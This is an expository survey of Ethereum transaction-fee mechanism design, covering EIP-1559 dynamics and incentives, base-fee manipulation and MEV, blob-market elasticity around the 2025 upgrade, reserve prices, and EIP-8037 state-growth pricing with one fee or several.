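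Under EIP-1559, every transaction in a block pays the same base fee per unit of gas, and the protocol destroys this money. Senders can add a tip for the producer, and they set a cap on the total. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, gives an example with a base fee of 100 gwei. A sender with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104. A sender with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, of which the producer gets 5.

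Let b be the base fee, g the gas used in the current block and T a target. The base fee for the next block is

b′ = b(1 + (g − T)/(8T))

Blocks can hold up to 2T, twice the target. An empty block lowers the fee by 12.5 percent, a full block raises it by 12.5 percent, and a block exactly at the target leaves it unchanged. Blocks have room above the target because the chain records only the transactions that were included. If blocks were capped at T, a full block could mean either that the fee was right or that it was far too low.

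### Whether the fee settles

In another of Roughgarden's examples, users want 30 million units of gas per block at a price of zero and 150,000 fewer for each gwei the price rises. The target is 12.5 million, so the right price, at which demand meets the target, is about 116.7 gwei. If the fee starts at 100 gwei, users want 15 million units, which is 20 percent above the target, so the fee rises by 2.5 percent. Near the right price, each block closes 17.5 percent of the remaining gap.

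The formula finds this price even if the designer doesn't know the demand curve. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, a leader who kept adjusting to the follower's last move ended up at the wrong quantity. Adjustment works better here because the designer has already chosen the quantity, T, and each block shows whether users want more or less than that. To choose T, the designer still has to judge what the network can handle.

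How quickly the fee approaches the right price depends on the elasticity of demand. Each block removes a fraction of the gap equal to the elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, divided by 8. In the example, the elasticity is 1.4 at the right price. If it were above 8, the fee would overshoot, and if it were above 16, the fee would move further away with every block.

Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* that the base fee settles if its adjustment rate (1/8 in Ethereum) is small enough for the demand. At higher rates, the fee can become chaotic in the mathematical sense. It stays within bounds, but blocks can swing between full and empty.

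Suppose, as an extreme case, that users value gas at exactly 100 gwei and want more than a block can hold. Blocks are full whenever the price is below 100 gwei and empty whenever it is above, so the fee never settles. One full block and one empty block multiply the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, which lowers it by 1.6 percent. For the fee to stay near 100 gwei, about 53 percent of blocks must therefore be full, which puts the average block 6.3 percent above the target.

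This is also the worst case. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that the long-run average block size lies between the target and about 6.3 percent above it, even if the fee is chaotic. Ethereum's blocks averaged 2.9 percent above the target at first, and 2.0 percent after the network switched from proof of work to proof of stake. With an exponential formula, rises and falls in the fee cancel exactly, so the overshoot disappears. Ethereum later used a closer approximation to that formula for its separate fee on rollup data.

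A designer can also choose the adjustment rate without predicting demand. In *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026) ask what it would cost to push average use above a safe level for a given period. Under the exponential rule, the cheapest way is usually to leave blocks empty until the fee falls to its minimum, then use exactly the target amount in each block for as long as possible, and fill every block at the end. The designer can choose a rate at which even this pattern costs more than anyone could plausibly spend. This is feasible because fees rise quickly. Under Ethereum's formula, eight minutes of full blocks (40 in a row) multiply the base fee by 111.

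### Three tests for a single block

Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, judges fee rules by how users and producers respond within one block. He applies three tests:

- Users have a bid that is best for them whatever others bid, provided that the producer follows the rules. Such a rule can always be restated so that the best bid is the truth.
- A producer who cares only about the current block earns the most by choosing the transactions the rules intend and adding no fake ones.
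- Users have a way of bidding, never at a loss, that leaves no room for a private deal with the producer that would make everyone in the deal better off.

The second test rules out a standard remedy for guesswork in auctions, which is to charge all winners the lowest winning bid. Suppose a block has three places and the highest bids are 10, 8 and 3. An honest producer collects 3 from each user, or 9 in total. If it replaces the lowest bid with a fake one of 8, it collects 8 from each of the two real users, or 16 in total.

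Under EIP-1559, the base fee is already fixed when users bid, so the rest of the game can be solved backward. The producer moves last and, as long as there is room in the block, includes any transaction whose tip covers the small cost of including it. Users therefore don't have to guess what others will bid. Those who value inclusion at more than the base fee plus the producer's cost should offer a tip that just covers that cost, and everyone else should not bid.

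This reasoning holds if all the users willing to pay that price fit into one block and nobody bids more than their transaction is worth. In a sudden surge of demand, the block is too small and producers take the highest tips, so users are back in a first-price auction. If the right price doubles, the base fee catches up after six full blocks.

| Design | Users | Producers | Side deals |
|---|---|---|---|
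| First-price auction | fails | passes | passes |
| First-price auction, with part of each bid destroyed | fails | passes | fails |
| Everyone pays the lowest winning bid | nearly passes | fails | nearly passes |
| EIP-1559 | passes except in surges | passes | passes |
| EIP-1559, with the producer keeping some of the base fee | passes except in surges | passes | fails |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | passes | passes | passes except in surges |

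The last design is Roughgarden's own variant, in which nobody can offer a higher tip. Users therefore don't have to guess what to bid, even when demand surges, but during a surge those who most need their transactions included would want to pay the block producer privately.

### Why the base fee is destroyed

Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei, it costs the block producer 1 gwei to include a transaction, and a user values inclusion at 60 gwei. The base fee is meant to keep this user's transaction out of the block. But if the producer kept the base fee, the user could pay 100 gwei publicly and the producer could privately refund 50. The user would gain 10 gwei and the producer 49.

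Any transaction worth more than 1 gwei per unit of gas could get in this way, so the base fee would no longer keep anyone out. Users would negotiate over the refund, which would recreate the old auction. Destroying half of the base fee would only raise this minimum to 51 gwei. When the protocol destroys all of it, the producer has nothing to refund, and a deal is profitable only if the transaction is worth more than 101 gwei, in which case the base fee is meant to let it in.

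Destroying money without a base fee doesn't work either. In a first-price auction that destroys half of each bid, a user who would have bid 80 could bid almost nothing and pay the producer 60 privately. The user would save 20 and the producer would earn 20 more. EIP-1559 prevents this because earlier blocks have already fixed the base fee, so nothing in the current block can lower it.

Buterin had earlier argued for destroying fees because doing so shares out the revenue without rewarding people who open extra accounts. Preventing side deals is a separate reason, and for that the designer only has to keep the fees from the current block's producer. Roughgarden suggests dividing them among the producers of later blocks as an alternative to destroying them.

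### Why no rule passes every test

Roughgarden conjectured that no fee rule always passes all three tests. Chung and Shi (2021) proved a strong version of this in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*. They assume that block space is limited, each user submits a single number as a bid, everybody cares only about the current block, and a failed bid costs nothing. Under these assumptions, if truthful bidding is always best for users and no deal between the producer and a single user is ever profitable, the rule can never include any transaction. Allowing the rule to choose transactions at random doesn't change this result.

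The proof for rules without randomness first shows that the producer must earn nothing. If truthful bidding is best, each successful user pays the lowest bid that would have got them in. Raising the bid further doesn't change what the user pays. It can't change the producer's income either, because if it did, the user and producer would agree on whichever bid earned the producer more. The same goes for bids too low to succeed. The producer's income also can't jump at the lowest successful bid, because a user whose value equals that bid hardly cares whether they get in and would take a small payment to switch. The producer's income is therefore the same whatever anyone bids. If everyone bids zero, there are no payments to pass on, so that income must be zero.

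The limit on block size matters only in the second part. Suppose the rule includes a user who bids 10 in some situation. Now add a crowd of users who value inclusion at 11, too many to fit into a block, so at least one is left out. The producer can ask this user to bid 10, then build the block as if they were the original bidder and the rest of the crowd didn't exist. The user gains at least 1, and the producer loses nothing because it earns nothing either way. The rule fails because this deal leaves the two jointly better off.

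The first part holds for blocks of any size, even unlimited ones. A rule that charges users and passes both tests must give the producer none of that money. EIP-1559 comes close to this in calm periods, when tips only cover the producer's costs.

Chung and Shi also avoided the result by dropping the assumption that failed bids are free. A bid that fails now may succeed in a later block, and its sender then has to pay. In the simplest version of their auction, a block might list four bids but accept only the highest two. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 3, the two winners pay 5 each, the producer gets the sum of the rejected bids, 5 + 3 = 8, and the protocol destroys the other 2. A fake bid of 7 would raise the producer's income to 12, but the producer might later have to pay 7 for it.

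Tang and Yao (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism for Proof-of-Stake Protocol*, argue that this auction can fail when producers care about the long run, because they can use extra income to buy more stake and so get more turns producing blocks. They propose a version that restricts bids to fixed steps. Wu, Shi and Chung (2023), in *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, show that producers can earn much more if the designer can assume that enough users are honest.

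### Users who can wait

The three tests treat each block as a user's only chance, but a transaction that doesn't get in stays in the waiting pool. *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (Babaioff and Nisan, 2025) studies users who lose nothing by waiting. It compares the exponential form of EIP-1559 with the best schedule possible if every future transaction were known in advance and no block could exceed the target. With an adjustment rate of 1/8, the formula achieves at least 88 percent of the best schedule's total value, provided it gets some extra blocks at the end.

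The number of extra blocks doesn't depend on the length of the comparison period. If the most valuable transaction is worth a million times the minimum fee per unit of gas, and no transaction takes up more than half the target, about 220 extra blocks are enough, or roughly 45 minutes.

Waiting helps because a high fee only postpones transactions. For example, while the fee is above 50 gwei, blocks contain only transactions worth more than 50 gwei. Over a long stretch, these blocks average about the target size, so even the best schedule couldn't have included many more of those transactions. Once the fee falls below 50 gwei and there is room, all those still waiting get in.

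The guarantee doesn't depend on how producers choose among eligible transactions, as long as they don't leave out any that would still fit. But it assumes that users state their true values, and patient users may have a reason not to. If the fee is 100 now and usually falls to 80 at night, a user with a value of 120 may set a cap of 85 and wait. Babaioff and Nisan suggest that users who fear missing out will still bid truthfully, but leave a full analysis for later work.

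Their result also doesn't hold when some users can wait forever and others lose value over time, however slowly. Any rule that uses only past and current information then loses about 5 percent of the possible value in some cases. Losses are also unavoidable when blocks have separate limits for three or more resources.

### Producers who leave blocks empty

Producers can look ahead too. A producer that leaves its block empty lowers the next base fee by 12.5 percent, but it gives up its tips, and the benefit may go to whoever produces the next block. Roughgarden compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which all producers would gain from a low base fee but each would rather have others give up their tips to lower it. According to EIP-1559, a producer would need more than half of the network's power to profit on its own.

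In *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023) show that a smaller share can be enough. Suppose the base fee is normally 100 gwei, the tip is 4, and demand is the same for every block. A producer leaves its first block empty, so the base fee falls to 87.5. If it also produces the next block, it fills that block only to the target, which keeps the fee at 87.5. At that fee, more users want to be included than it will accept, so it can charge a tip of 14.5. Its users also gain, because they pay 102 in total instead of 104.

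The producer's income per unit of gas at the target is then:

| Strategy | First block | Each further block in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the first block empty | 0 | 14.5 |

If the producer has a share p of the power, it gets each further block with probability p. An unbroken run of turns earns 4/(1 − p) on average if it follows the rules and 14.5p/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Leaving the first block empty therefore pays if p is above 4/14.5, or about 28 percent. With a tip of t and a saving of r for users, the general condition is

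p > t/(b/8 + t − r)

One organization controlled more than 30 percent of Ethereum's stake in 2023, according to figures that Azouvi and colleagues cite. They also say that a producer with 20 percent could attack the protocol, but by their formula, this requires a tip below about 2.8 percent of the base fee if users save half of the tip. EIP-1559 is meant to keep tips small, and small tips make it cheaper to produce an empty block.

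Other producers can undo the attack. A rival that finds the base fee at 87.5 can fill its block to twice the target, collect tips from the additional users and push the fee back to 98.4. But a large rival may prefer to stop at the target and keep the fee low for its own next turn. If the first producer has 30 percent of the power and filling the block would earn the rival only 20 percent more than stopping at the target, the rival stops at the target if its own share is above about 22 percent. If its share were above 27 percent, it would also start leaving blocks empty itself. That threshold is only slightly lower than it would be without any help. In this model, small producers do better by filling their blocks, so the attack doesn't spread to them.

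The attack is easier when producers know their turns in advance, and after the switch to proof of stake they knew them 32 to 62 blocks ahead. A producer that knows it has two blocks in a row can earn 14.5 from the second block by attacking, compared with 4 + 4 from following the rules, so the attack is more profitable whatever its share of the stake. A producer with 1 percent of the stake has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting any given pair of consecutive blocks, but it takes no risk when it does.

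Users can also start the attack by paying a producer slightly more than its lost tips to leave a block empty. With the same numbers, this is profitable for a user who needs more than about a third of the next block's gas target.

A lower adjustment rate would make manipulation harder but slow the fee's response to real changes in demand. At a rate of 1/16 instead of 1/8, a producer would need about 48 percent of the power, but the fee would take 12 full blocks to double instead of 6. Azouvi and colleagues propose basing the fee on an average of past block sizes, weighted toward recent blocks. If each block counts half as much as the one after it, an empty block lowers the next fee by only 6.25 percent, and doubling takes 7 full blocks. In their simulations, this makes the attack unprofitable in many but not all cases.

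### Profits from ordering transactions

Besides earning fees, block producers can profit by choosing the order of the transactions in their blocks and adding their own. If a user is about to make a large purchase on an exchange that runs on Ethereum, the producer can buy first and sell at a higher price afterwards. Researchers call such profits maximal extractable value, or MEV.

These profits can make side deals worthwhile even though the protocol destroys the base fee. Suppose the base fee is 100, the producer's cost is 1, and a trade is worth 95 to a user, who should therefore stay out. If the producer can earn 10 by trading right after this user, the trade is worth 105 to the two of them together and costs them 101. The producer can pay the user 8 to send it, which leaves the user with 3 and the producer with 1. Users also no longer have a simple best bid in crowded blocks, because a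 producer may choose a transaction it can profit from in other ways over one with a higher tip. Roughgarden notes that private markets between users and producers were already common on Ethereum in 2021.

On the other hand, ordering profits make it more expensive to leave a block empty. If they add 4 gwei per unit of gas to the income from every nonempty block, the share needed for Azouvi and colleagues' attack rises from 28 to 43 percent. The increase is smaller if most of the profit comes from a few transactions, because the producer can include those and leave the rest of the block empty.

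One proposed way to keep block producers from profiting from the order of transactions is to hide what the transactions do until they are in a block. Azouvi and colleagues point out that this wouldn't stop producers from manipulating the base fee, which depends only on the size of blocks. Hiding transactions could even make manipulation more attractive, because a producer that expects no profit from ordering gives up less by leaving a block empty.

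## The price of rollup data: a measured response

The models so far assume that followers buy less when the price goes up. How much less is hard to measure on a running blockchain, because a rule like Ethereum's base fee raises the price whenever demand grows, so high prices and heavy use appear together. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (Anchuri and Mamageishvili, 2026) compares fees and gas use in 16.9 million hourly account records from Arbitrum, a network that relies on Ethereum. Without a correction for this effect, accounts appear to use slightly more gas when fees are higher.

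To avoid this problem, Anchuri and Mamageishvili used the fee that each account faced when it was last active, which current demand cannot have caused. They estimated an elasticity of −0.036 on Arbitrum and −0.006 on Ethereum itself. But these figures cover only the gas that an account uses for a given number of transactions, so they leave out the effect of users sending fewer transactions when fees rise. Busy periods can also last for hours, so an earlier fee may still partly reflect current demand.

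A cleaner test needs a price change that demand did not cause. Ethereum's market for rollup data had one on May 7, 2025.

### Rollups, blobs and the fee formula

A rollup is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts compressed data about them to Ethereum, so that others can check the results. Arbitrum and Base are the two largest buyers of space for this data. Rollups originally posted it as calldata, the data field of an ordinary transaction, which stays on the chain permanently. Since March 2024, they have been able to buy blobs instead. A blob holds 128 kibibytes of data, which Ethereum's machines keep for about 18 days. A rollup pays for the whole blob even if it fills only half.

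Buterin, Feist and colleagues (2022), in *EIP-4844*, proposed blobs and the rule that prices them. Let E be the running total of blob space used above the target, which cannot fall below zero, and let U be a constant. The fee per unit of blob space is

e^(E/U) wei

A wei is a billionth of a gwei and a blob contains 131,072 units, so a whole blob costs less than a billionth of a dollar when E is zero. The target was initially 3 blobs per block and the maximum was 6. A full block raised the fee by 12.5 percent, and an empty one lowered it by 11.1 percent. The protocol destroys the blob fee, as it does the base fee for ordinary transactions.

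Rollups have not always responded as theory predicts. Crapis, Felten and Mamageishvili (2023), in *EIP-4844 Economics and Rollup Strategies*, expected rollups with little traffic to keep using ordinary block space (calldata), because they would have to wait too long to fill a blob. On June 20, 2024, a coin giveaway on Arbitrum caused a rush for blobs, and the price of one rose from almost nothing to $3,450. Heimbach and Milionis (2025), in *The Early Days of the Ethereum Blob Fee Market and Lessons Learnt*, report that no rollup appears to have switched back to calldata, even when it was cheaper. They take this as a sign that the rollups were not prepared for such a surge. An operator can switch to calldata at short notice only if the software for switching is ready, even though a model would count calldata among the rollup's options.

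### The upgrade of May 2025

From October 2024 until the upgrade, rollups bought about 97 percent of the target. In the four weeks before the upgrade, a blob cost an average of 0.00082 ETH, Ethereum's currency, or about $1.40. The upgrade implemented *EIP-7691* (Jayanthi, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which doubled the target to 6 blobs and raised the maximum to 9. Developers had set the date weeks in advance.

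The proposal also made U about 50 percent larger. Because E carried over, a fee of F wei per unit became F^(2/3) wei in the first block. This step alone would have cut the cost of a blob from its pre-upgrade average of $1.40 to less than a tenth of a cent before any rollup reacted. Purchases were well below the new target, so the fee kept falling and reached 1 wei within a day.

*Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (Ghasemlu, 2026) compares the blobs that 15 rollups bought in the 28 days before the upgrade with those they bought in the 28 days after. The calculation allows each rollup its own average and steady trend, and adjusts for the day of the week. To see how large a change could arise by chance, Ghasemlu repeats it for 516 placebo dates, on which capacity did not change. The spread of those results gives the first interval in the table.

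| Measure | Change | Interval from placebo dates | Interval from differences among rollups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs bought by 15 rollups | +24% | +8% to +40% | −8% to +52% |
| Blobs bought by all 49 identified rollups | +21% | +7% to +36% | −5% to +40% |
| Blobs per rollup transaction, 15 rollups | −3% | −20% to +12% | −7% to +10% |

To turn the main result into an elasticity, Ghasemlu assumes that the number of blobs bought at a price p is

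Q = A e^(ηp)

The rise of 24 percent is 0.211 on a logarithmic scale, and the estimated fall in price is 0.90 thousandths of an ETH, so η = −0.235. The elasticity at price p is ηp, which is −0.19 at the pre-upgrade price of 0.82 and −0.31 at the top of the interval. The estimated fall is larger than the pre-upgrade price because the calculation removes a trend. With a fall of 0.82, the elasticity at the pre-upgrade price would be −0.21.

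Under this formula, demand becomes more elastic as the price rises, and the elasticity reaches −1 at about $7 per blob. The upgrade allows a comparison of only two price levels, so it cannot confirm that demand follows this curve. Nine days in the first two periods of the blob market had average fees above the range in the experiment, and those days produced 27 percent of all blob fees paid in the two periods.

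### Why the response may be smaller still

ETH rose by 22 percent on the day after the upgrade. A rally like that brings more trading to rollups, which then need more blobs at any given price. The upgrade also made calldata more expensive, which would have pushed any rollup still using it towards blobs. Both changes would add to the measured increase, so Ghasemlu treats 24 percent as an upper bound on the response to the price. The bound applies only to the response within four weeks. Over the seven months after the upgrade, rollups bought an average of 4.56 blobs per block, over 50 percent more than in the congested months before it. Some of this increase may be a slower response to cheap blobs, but ordinary growth could also explain it.

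Ghasemlu originally planned to remove the effect of trading by measuring blobs per rollup transaction, and committed to this in writing before looking at the results. This was on the assumption that blob fees were too small to affect how many transactions people sent through rollups. But before the upgrade, blob space for one transaction cost about as much as the whole median fee on many rollups. When blobs became cheap, median fees on rollups that bought them fell by 31 percent relative to similar networks that did not, and transactions rose by 32 percent, although neither estimate is precise.

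If cheaper blobs bring in 24 percent more transactions and each needs the same space, total blob purchases rise by 24 percent, but the planned measure, blobs per transaction, does not change. Ghasemlu therefore made total purchases the main measure and published the reason for the change. The change weakened the paper's conclusion that demand is inelastic, since the original measure showed almost no response. This makes it less likely that the new measure was chosen after seeing the data to get a preferred result.

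### One event and one large buyer

None of the 516 placebo dates produced an increase as large as the upgrade's, but their results are not independent. The dates are nearly all consecutive days, and each calculation uses a 57-day window, counting the day left out, so most of the windows overlap. The whole period has room for only about ten that do not. The placebo dates also cannot rule out that another event coinciding with the upgrade, such as the rally in ETH, caused the increase.

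The result also depends heavily on Base, which accounts for 78 percent of the variation behind the second interval in the table. That interval reflects how differently the rollups behaved, and it includes zero. Of the 14 rollups that Ghasemlu could examine separately, 11 bought more after the upgrade, so the increase was not confined to Base. But a different response by Base alone could have changed the total considerably.

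The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against a large response than for a small one. Both intervals exclude an elasticity as strong as −1 at the original price. Across 450 versions of the calculation with different periods and methods, none gave an elasticity that strong, and the median was −0.22. In about 13 percent of them, purchases fell when the price fell, but all of these used only 14 days on either side of the price change.

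### A minimum price for blobs

When blobs are almost free, the fee formula has little effect on demand, because a rollup also pays ordinary gas to post them. *Understanding Minimum Blob Base Fees*, by Data Always, reports that in the summer of 2024 this gas cost Base about 7 cents per blob and Taiko, another rollup, about $3. Doubling a blob fee of a billionth of a dollar would not have changed either company's demand for blobs.

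When demand picks up, the fee has to climb from 1 wei before it can discourage anyone, and until then rollups compete for space by paying tips. In the rush of June 2024, the climb took nearly six hours, though it would have taken only 51 minutes if every block had been full.

*EIP-7918* (Elowsson, Adams and D'Amato, 2025) proposed a reserve price for blobs, which took effect on December 3, 2025. It sets the minimum price of a blob at roughly the base fee for 8,192 units of ordinary gas, about two fifths of the gas in a simple transfer. If the price is below this level, the running total E cannot fall and rises with use, which pushes the fee back up. For a rollup that spends 10,500 units of gas to post each blob, the blob fee then makes up at least 44 percent of the total before tips, so any further increase noticeably raises what the rollup pays.

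One critic objected in a forum discussion of *EIP-7918* that blobs and ordinary gas are complements, like appliances and electricity. The critic argued that expensive electricity may reduce demand for appliances but is no reason to charge more for them. Elowsson and colleagues partly answer this with a second argument. A machine has to check a blob before passing it on, which takes about 15 times as much computing as an operation for which Ethereum charges 50,000 units of gas. By that measure, the reserve price covers only a small part of the work that a blob causes.

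The reserve price soon set the fee in most blocks. Its share was 29.5 percent in the first week, rose to 76.9 percent after Ethereum raised the target to 10 blobs on December 9, and reached 87.0 percent after a further increase to 14 on January 7, 2026. Rollups did not use the added space. MigaLabs' *Blob Analysis after Fusaka and BPO Updates* reports that the median number of blobs per block fell from 6 to 4.

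Ghasemlu estimates the loss from charging for space that would otherwise go unused. This loss is the value of the blobs that rollups would have bought at a price of zero but not at the reserve price. Over 296 days, it came to 0.40 ETH, or $1,241, under the main estimate of demand. Even with the most elastic demand Ghasemlu considers, it was 2.6 ETH, or about $8,000. If processing each blob uses real resources, the loss is smaller, because some of the missing blobs were worth less than the resources needed to process them.

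These figures are small mostly because the reserve price is so low. After January 2026, rollups paid an average of less than half a cent per blob, and a price that low can do little harm under almost any plausible demand curve. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what a reserve price of a dollar would do.

### When the price mainly decides who pays

If the designer charges $1.40 per blob when there is space to spare, the estimated demand elasticity of −0.19 implies that rollups lose about 10 cents in forgone purchases for every dollar the protocol collects. The protocol destroys that dollar, but this only transfers value from rollups or their users to everyone who holds ETH.

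In the 14 months before the upgrade, rollups paid 4,704 ETH, or $14.8 million. About two thirds of this came from the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when rollups used nearly all of the target. Someone had to go without space in those months, so an auction would probably have collected a similar amount. In the seven months after the upgrade, rollups paid less than 8 ETH in total.

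A designer who wants to limit use through the price has to raise it a lot. Under Ghasemlu's curve, reducing purchases by 10 percent from the level before the upgrade would have required raising the price from $1.40 to about $2.17. Small changes in demand therefore cause large swings in the fee. The formula can still reach the right price eventually, but what rollups pay depends more on the capacity the designer chooses than on the details of the formula.

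A leader seeking to maximize revenue, like Başar and Srikant's bandwidth provider, would charge about $7 per blob if it faced this demand curve and had plenty of capacity. The elasticity reaches −1 at that price. Ethereum's reserve price is far below $7.

### What rollup users pay

Rollups move second in a three-stage game. They respond to Ethereum's blob fee, and their users respond to the fees they charge. Ambrosia and Mizrach (2026) track median user fees on Arbitrum, Base and Optimism in *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem*. The next table compares their averages with Ghasemlu's figures for blobs, leaving out the first six days of the reserve price.

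| Target from | Blobs per block: target | Blobs per block: bought | Average price of a blob | Median user fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3 | 2.53 | $1.95 | $0.0095 |
| May 2025 | 6 | 4.56 | $0.0036 | $0.0019 |
| December 2025 | 10 | 4.66 | $0.0019 | $0.0013 |
| January 2026 | 14 | 4.20 | $0.0045 | $0.0015 |

Before blobs existed, the median user fee was $0.21. Ambrosia and Mizrach estimate that from January 2025 to March 2026, each additional blob in the target was associated with user fees about 4.6 percent lower. But the target changed on only three dates in that period, and it explains 9 percent of the variation in fees. They also estimate that blocks carried one to two blobs throughout the period, well below the counts by Ghasemlu and MigaLabs.

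The price of a blob per transaction helps explain the pattern. Rollups processed about 227 transactions a second in 2025, so each blob served very roughly 900 transactions in the congested months. At $1.40 per blob, each transaction's share is about $0.0016, enough for a cheaper blob to make a real difference to users. At 2026 prices, the share is less than a thousandth of a cent, or about half a percent of the median user fee.

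Raising the target to 10 and then 14 blobs could therefore do almost nothing for users. Ambrosia and Mizrach project that user fees will fall to $0.0001 by May 2027 if the target keeps rising by four blobs every 30 days. The target was still 14 in late September 2026, and rollups were using less than a third of it. Raising the target further would leave the reserve price in place, and even free blobs would barely lower what users pay.

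## Ethereum's new price for permanent storage

Ethereum's machines eventually delete blobs, but they have to keep some data permanently. Developers call this data the state. It includes every account, every smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), and every value that a contract has saved. In January 2026 the state took up about 390 gibibytes (GiB).

Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025) report in *EIP-8037* that new state more than tripled, from about 105 to 326 mebibytes (MiB) a day, after developers doubled the limit on gas per block from 30 to 60 million. Developers now plan to raise the limit to 200 million in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. If growth rose in proportion, the state would gain about 387 GiB a year. It would pass 650 GiB, the size at which machines begin to slow down, within a year.

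### Two meters and one fee

EIP-8037 makes new state cost more gas. The designer in the 2021 storage-fee model started from the cost of keeping each copy, but Silva and colleagues start from the amount of growth they will accept, 120 GiB a year. They assume a limit of 150 million gas per block, so the target is 75 million. With 2,628,000 blocks a year, the price of a byte is

75,000,000 × 2,628,000 / (120 × 2³⁰) ≈ 1,530 gas

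| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| Create an account | 25,000 | 183,600 |
| Save a new value | 20,000 | 97,920 |
| Publish a 24-kilobyte contract | 4.9 million | 37.8 million |

The price stays at 1,530 if the limit changes, so a limit of 200 million allows 160 GiB a year. An early version by Silva, Dietrichs and colleagues was stricter, aiming for 60 GiB a year at a limit of 300 million, where the current price would allow up to 240 GiB.

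The proposal also counts storage gas separately from all other gas, and each count can go up to the block limit. If they were counted together, the more expensive storage would take up room that other operations need. Users still pay the same base fee for both kinds of gas, and the larger count determines how that fee changes. If the target is 100 million and a block uses 60 million of ordinary gas and 120 million of storage gas, the fee rises for everyone because storage gas is above the target. With a single fee, a transaction can still state one gas limit and one price, as it does today.

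Because storage is metered separately, the fee keeps rising for as long as storage use averages more than its target, so growth should stay close to the chosen rate whatever the demand. This largely answers a participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-8037*, who objected that a higher price can't guarantee any particular growth rate because nobody knows the elasticity of demand for storage. The drawback is that if demand for storage is strong, people who store nothing also pay the higher fee.

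### Estimating demand from three capacity increases

Wu and Leonardos (2026), in *More Meters or More Prices?*, estimated how users respond to the fee. Maria Silva, the first author of EIP-8037, co-wrote the paper. The paper divides the resources transactions use into execution (computing and reading existing state), data (the bytes sent with a block) and storage (new state).

Developers raised the gas limit three times in 2025, and fees fell each time. For each increase, Wu and Leonardos compared the 35 days before with the 35 days after, leaving out the week around the change. They calculated the absolute value of the elasticity by dividing the rise in use by the fall in the fee, both on a logarithmic scale.

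| Gas limit, in millions | Change in fee | Execution | Data | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 36, February | −88% | 0.011 | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| 36 to 45, July | −59% | 0.223 | 0.323 | 0.339 |
| Estimate from these two | | 0.121 | 0.229 | 0.335 |
| 45 to 60, November (not used) | −71% | 0.180 | 0.086 | 0.413 |

The estimates are averages of the first two rows, plus 0.004 to match the response of total gas use. Wu and Leonardos left out November because an increase in blob capacity soon afterwards may have drawn rollup data away from ordinary blocks.

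The storage figure is fairly steady across the three events, but the execution figure is not. In February, the fee had started falling before the limit went up, so weaker demand may explain part of the drop. If demand had shrunk by 10 percent on its own, the true elasticity of total gas use in that event would be about 0.14 instead of the measured 0.09.

The three prices also fell together, since they were all the same base fee. People may have stored more because storage became cheaper, or because the execution that goes with it did. Wu and Leonardos assume that demand for each resource depends only on its own price, although a single transaction can use all three. Suppose 0.135 of storage's 0.335 elasticity was a response to cheaper execution. Making storage alone five times as expensive would then reduce its use by 28 percent, compared with 42 percent under their assumption.

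At the planned gas limit of 200 million, their model predicts that the base fee would fall as blocks grow until storage reached its target, with all other gas at about 71 percent of its own target. The base fee would then be roughly 200 times lower than in spring 2026, and a byte of storage would cost about 97 percent less in ETH, even though it took several times as much gas. The exact numbers are unreliable because they extrapolate far beyond the 2025 events, but the result shows that EIP-8037 need not make storage more expensive in ETH.

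Another uncertainty is what the meter counts. Silva and colleagues call their byte counts a lower bound because the counts omit the index that machines need to find each item. Wu and Leonardos's figures for February to May 2026 work out to about 133 MiB of new state a day by the new count, compared with the 326 MiB that Silva and colleagues measured earlier. Activity may have fallen between the two measurements, but if the index explains much of the gap, a goal of 120 GiB a year could let the database grow about twice that fast.

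### One fee or three

Wu and Leonardos use a small example to show why one fee leaves capacity unused. Execution and storage each have a target of 2 gas per block. At a price of p per unit, users want p^(−1/4) units of execution and p^(−1/2) units of storage. A unit of execution takes 1 gas and a unit of storage takes 4. If the fee per gas is b, total use is

Execution: b^(−1/4)

Storage: 4(4b)^(−1/2) = 2b^(−1/2)

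With a single fee b, storage reaches its target at b = 1, but execution then uses 1 gas, half its target. At a fee of 1/16, execution would reach its target, but storage would use 8 gas, four times its target. Separate fees of 1/16 for execution and 1 for storage bring both to their targets.

A designer who knows these demand curves can get the same result with one fee by counting a unit of storage as 64 gas instead of 4 and raising the storage target from 2 to 32. At a fee of 1/16, a unit of storage still costs 4, so users store as much as before. *Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* warns that much of Glamsterdam's added capacity will go to waste unless users spend about equally on the two kinds of gas, and similarly proposes changing the storage limit if they don't.

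But this works only while demand stays as the designer expected. When demand for either resource surges, the shared fee rises and discourages use of the other too. EIP-7999 proposes separate base fees for execution, data and storage, which would prevent this.

Wu and Leonardos simulated these designs using demand fluctuations from April and May 2026. The next table shows the results for a possible future limit of 500 million gas per block. In the version with three fees, this limit applies to execution, and data has a separate limit.

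| Design | Execution per block | Storage growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One fee, 1,530 gas per byte | 93 million | 403 GiB |
| One fee, more gas per byte to limit growth | 69 million | 122 GiB |
| One fee, storage gas and its limit both scaled up | 175 million | 86 GiB |
| Three fees | 221 million | about 120 GiB |

In this simulation, three fees allow 27 percent more execution than the best version with one fee. The gain ranges from 4 to 34 percent, with similarly few blocks near their limits, across five ways of dividing each block's available time between sending and processing. Most of the improvement over EIP-8037 comes from scaling up storage gas, which nearly doubles execution without adding a fee. But the designer has to estimate demand to choose the scale, which is about 6,300 here. Separate fees adjust to demand without such an estimate.

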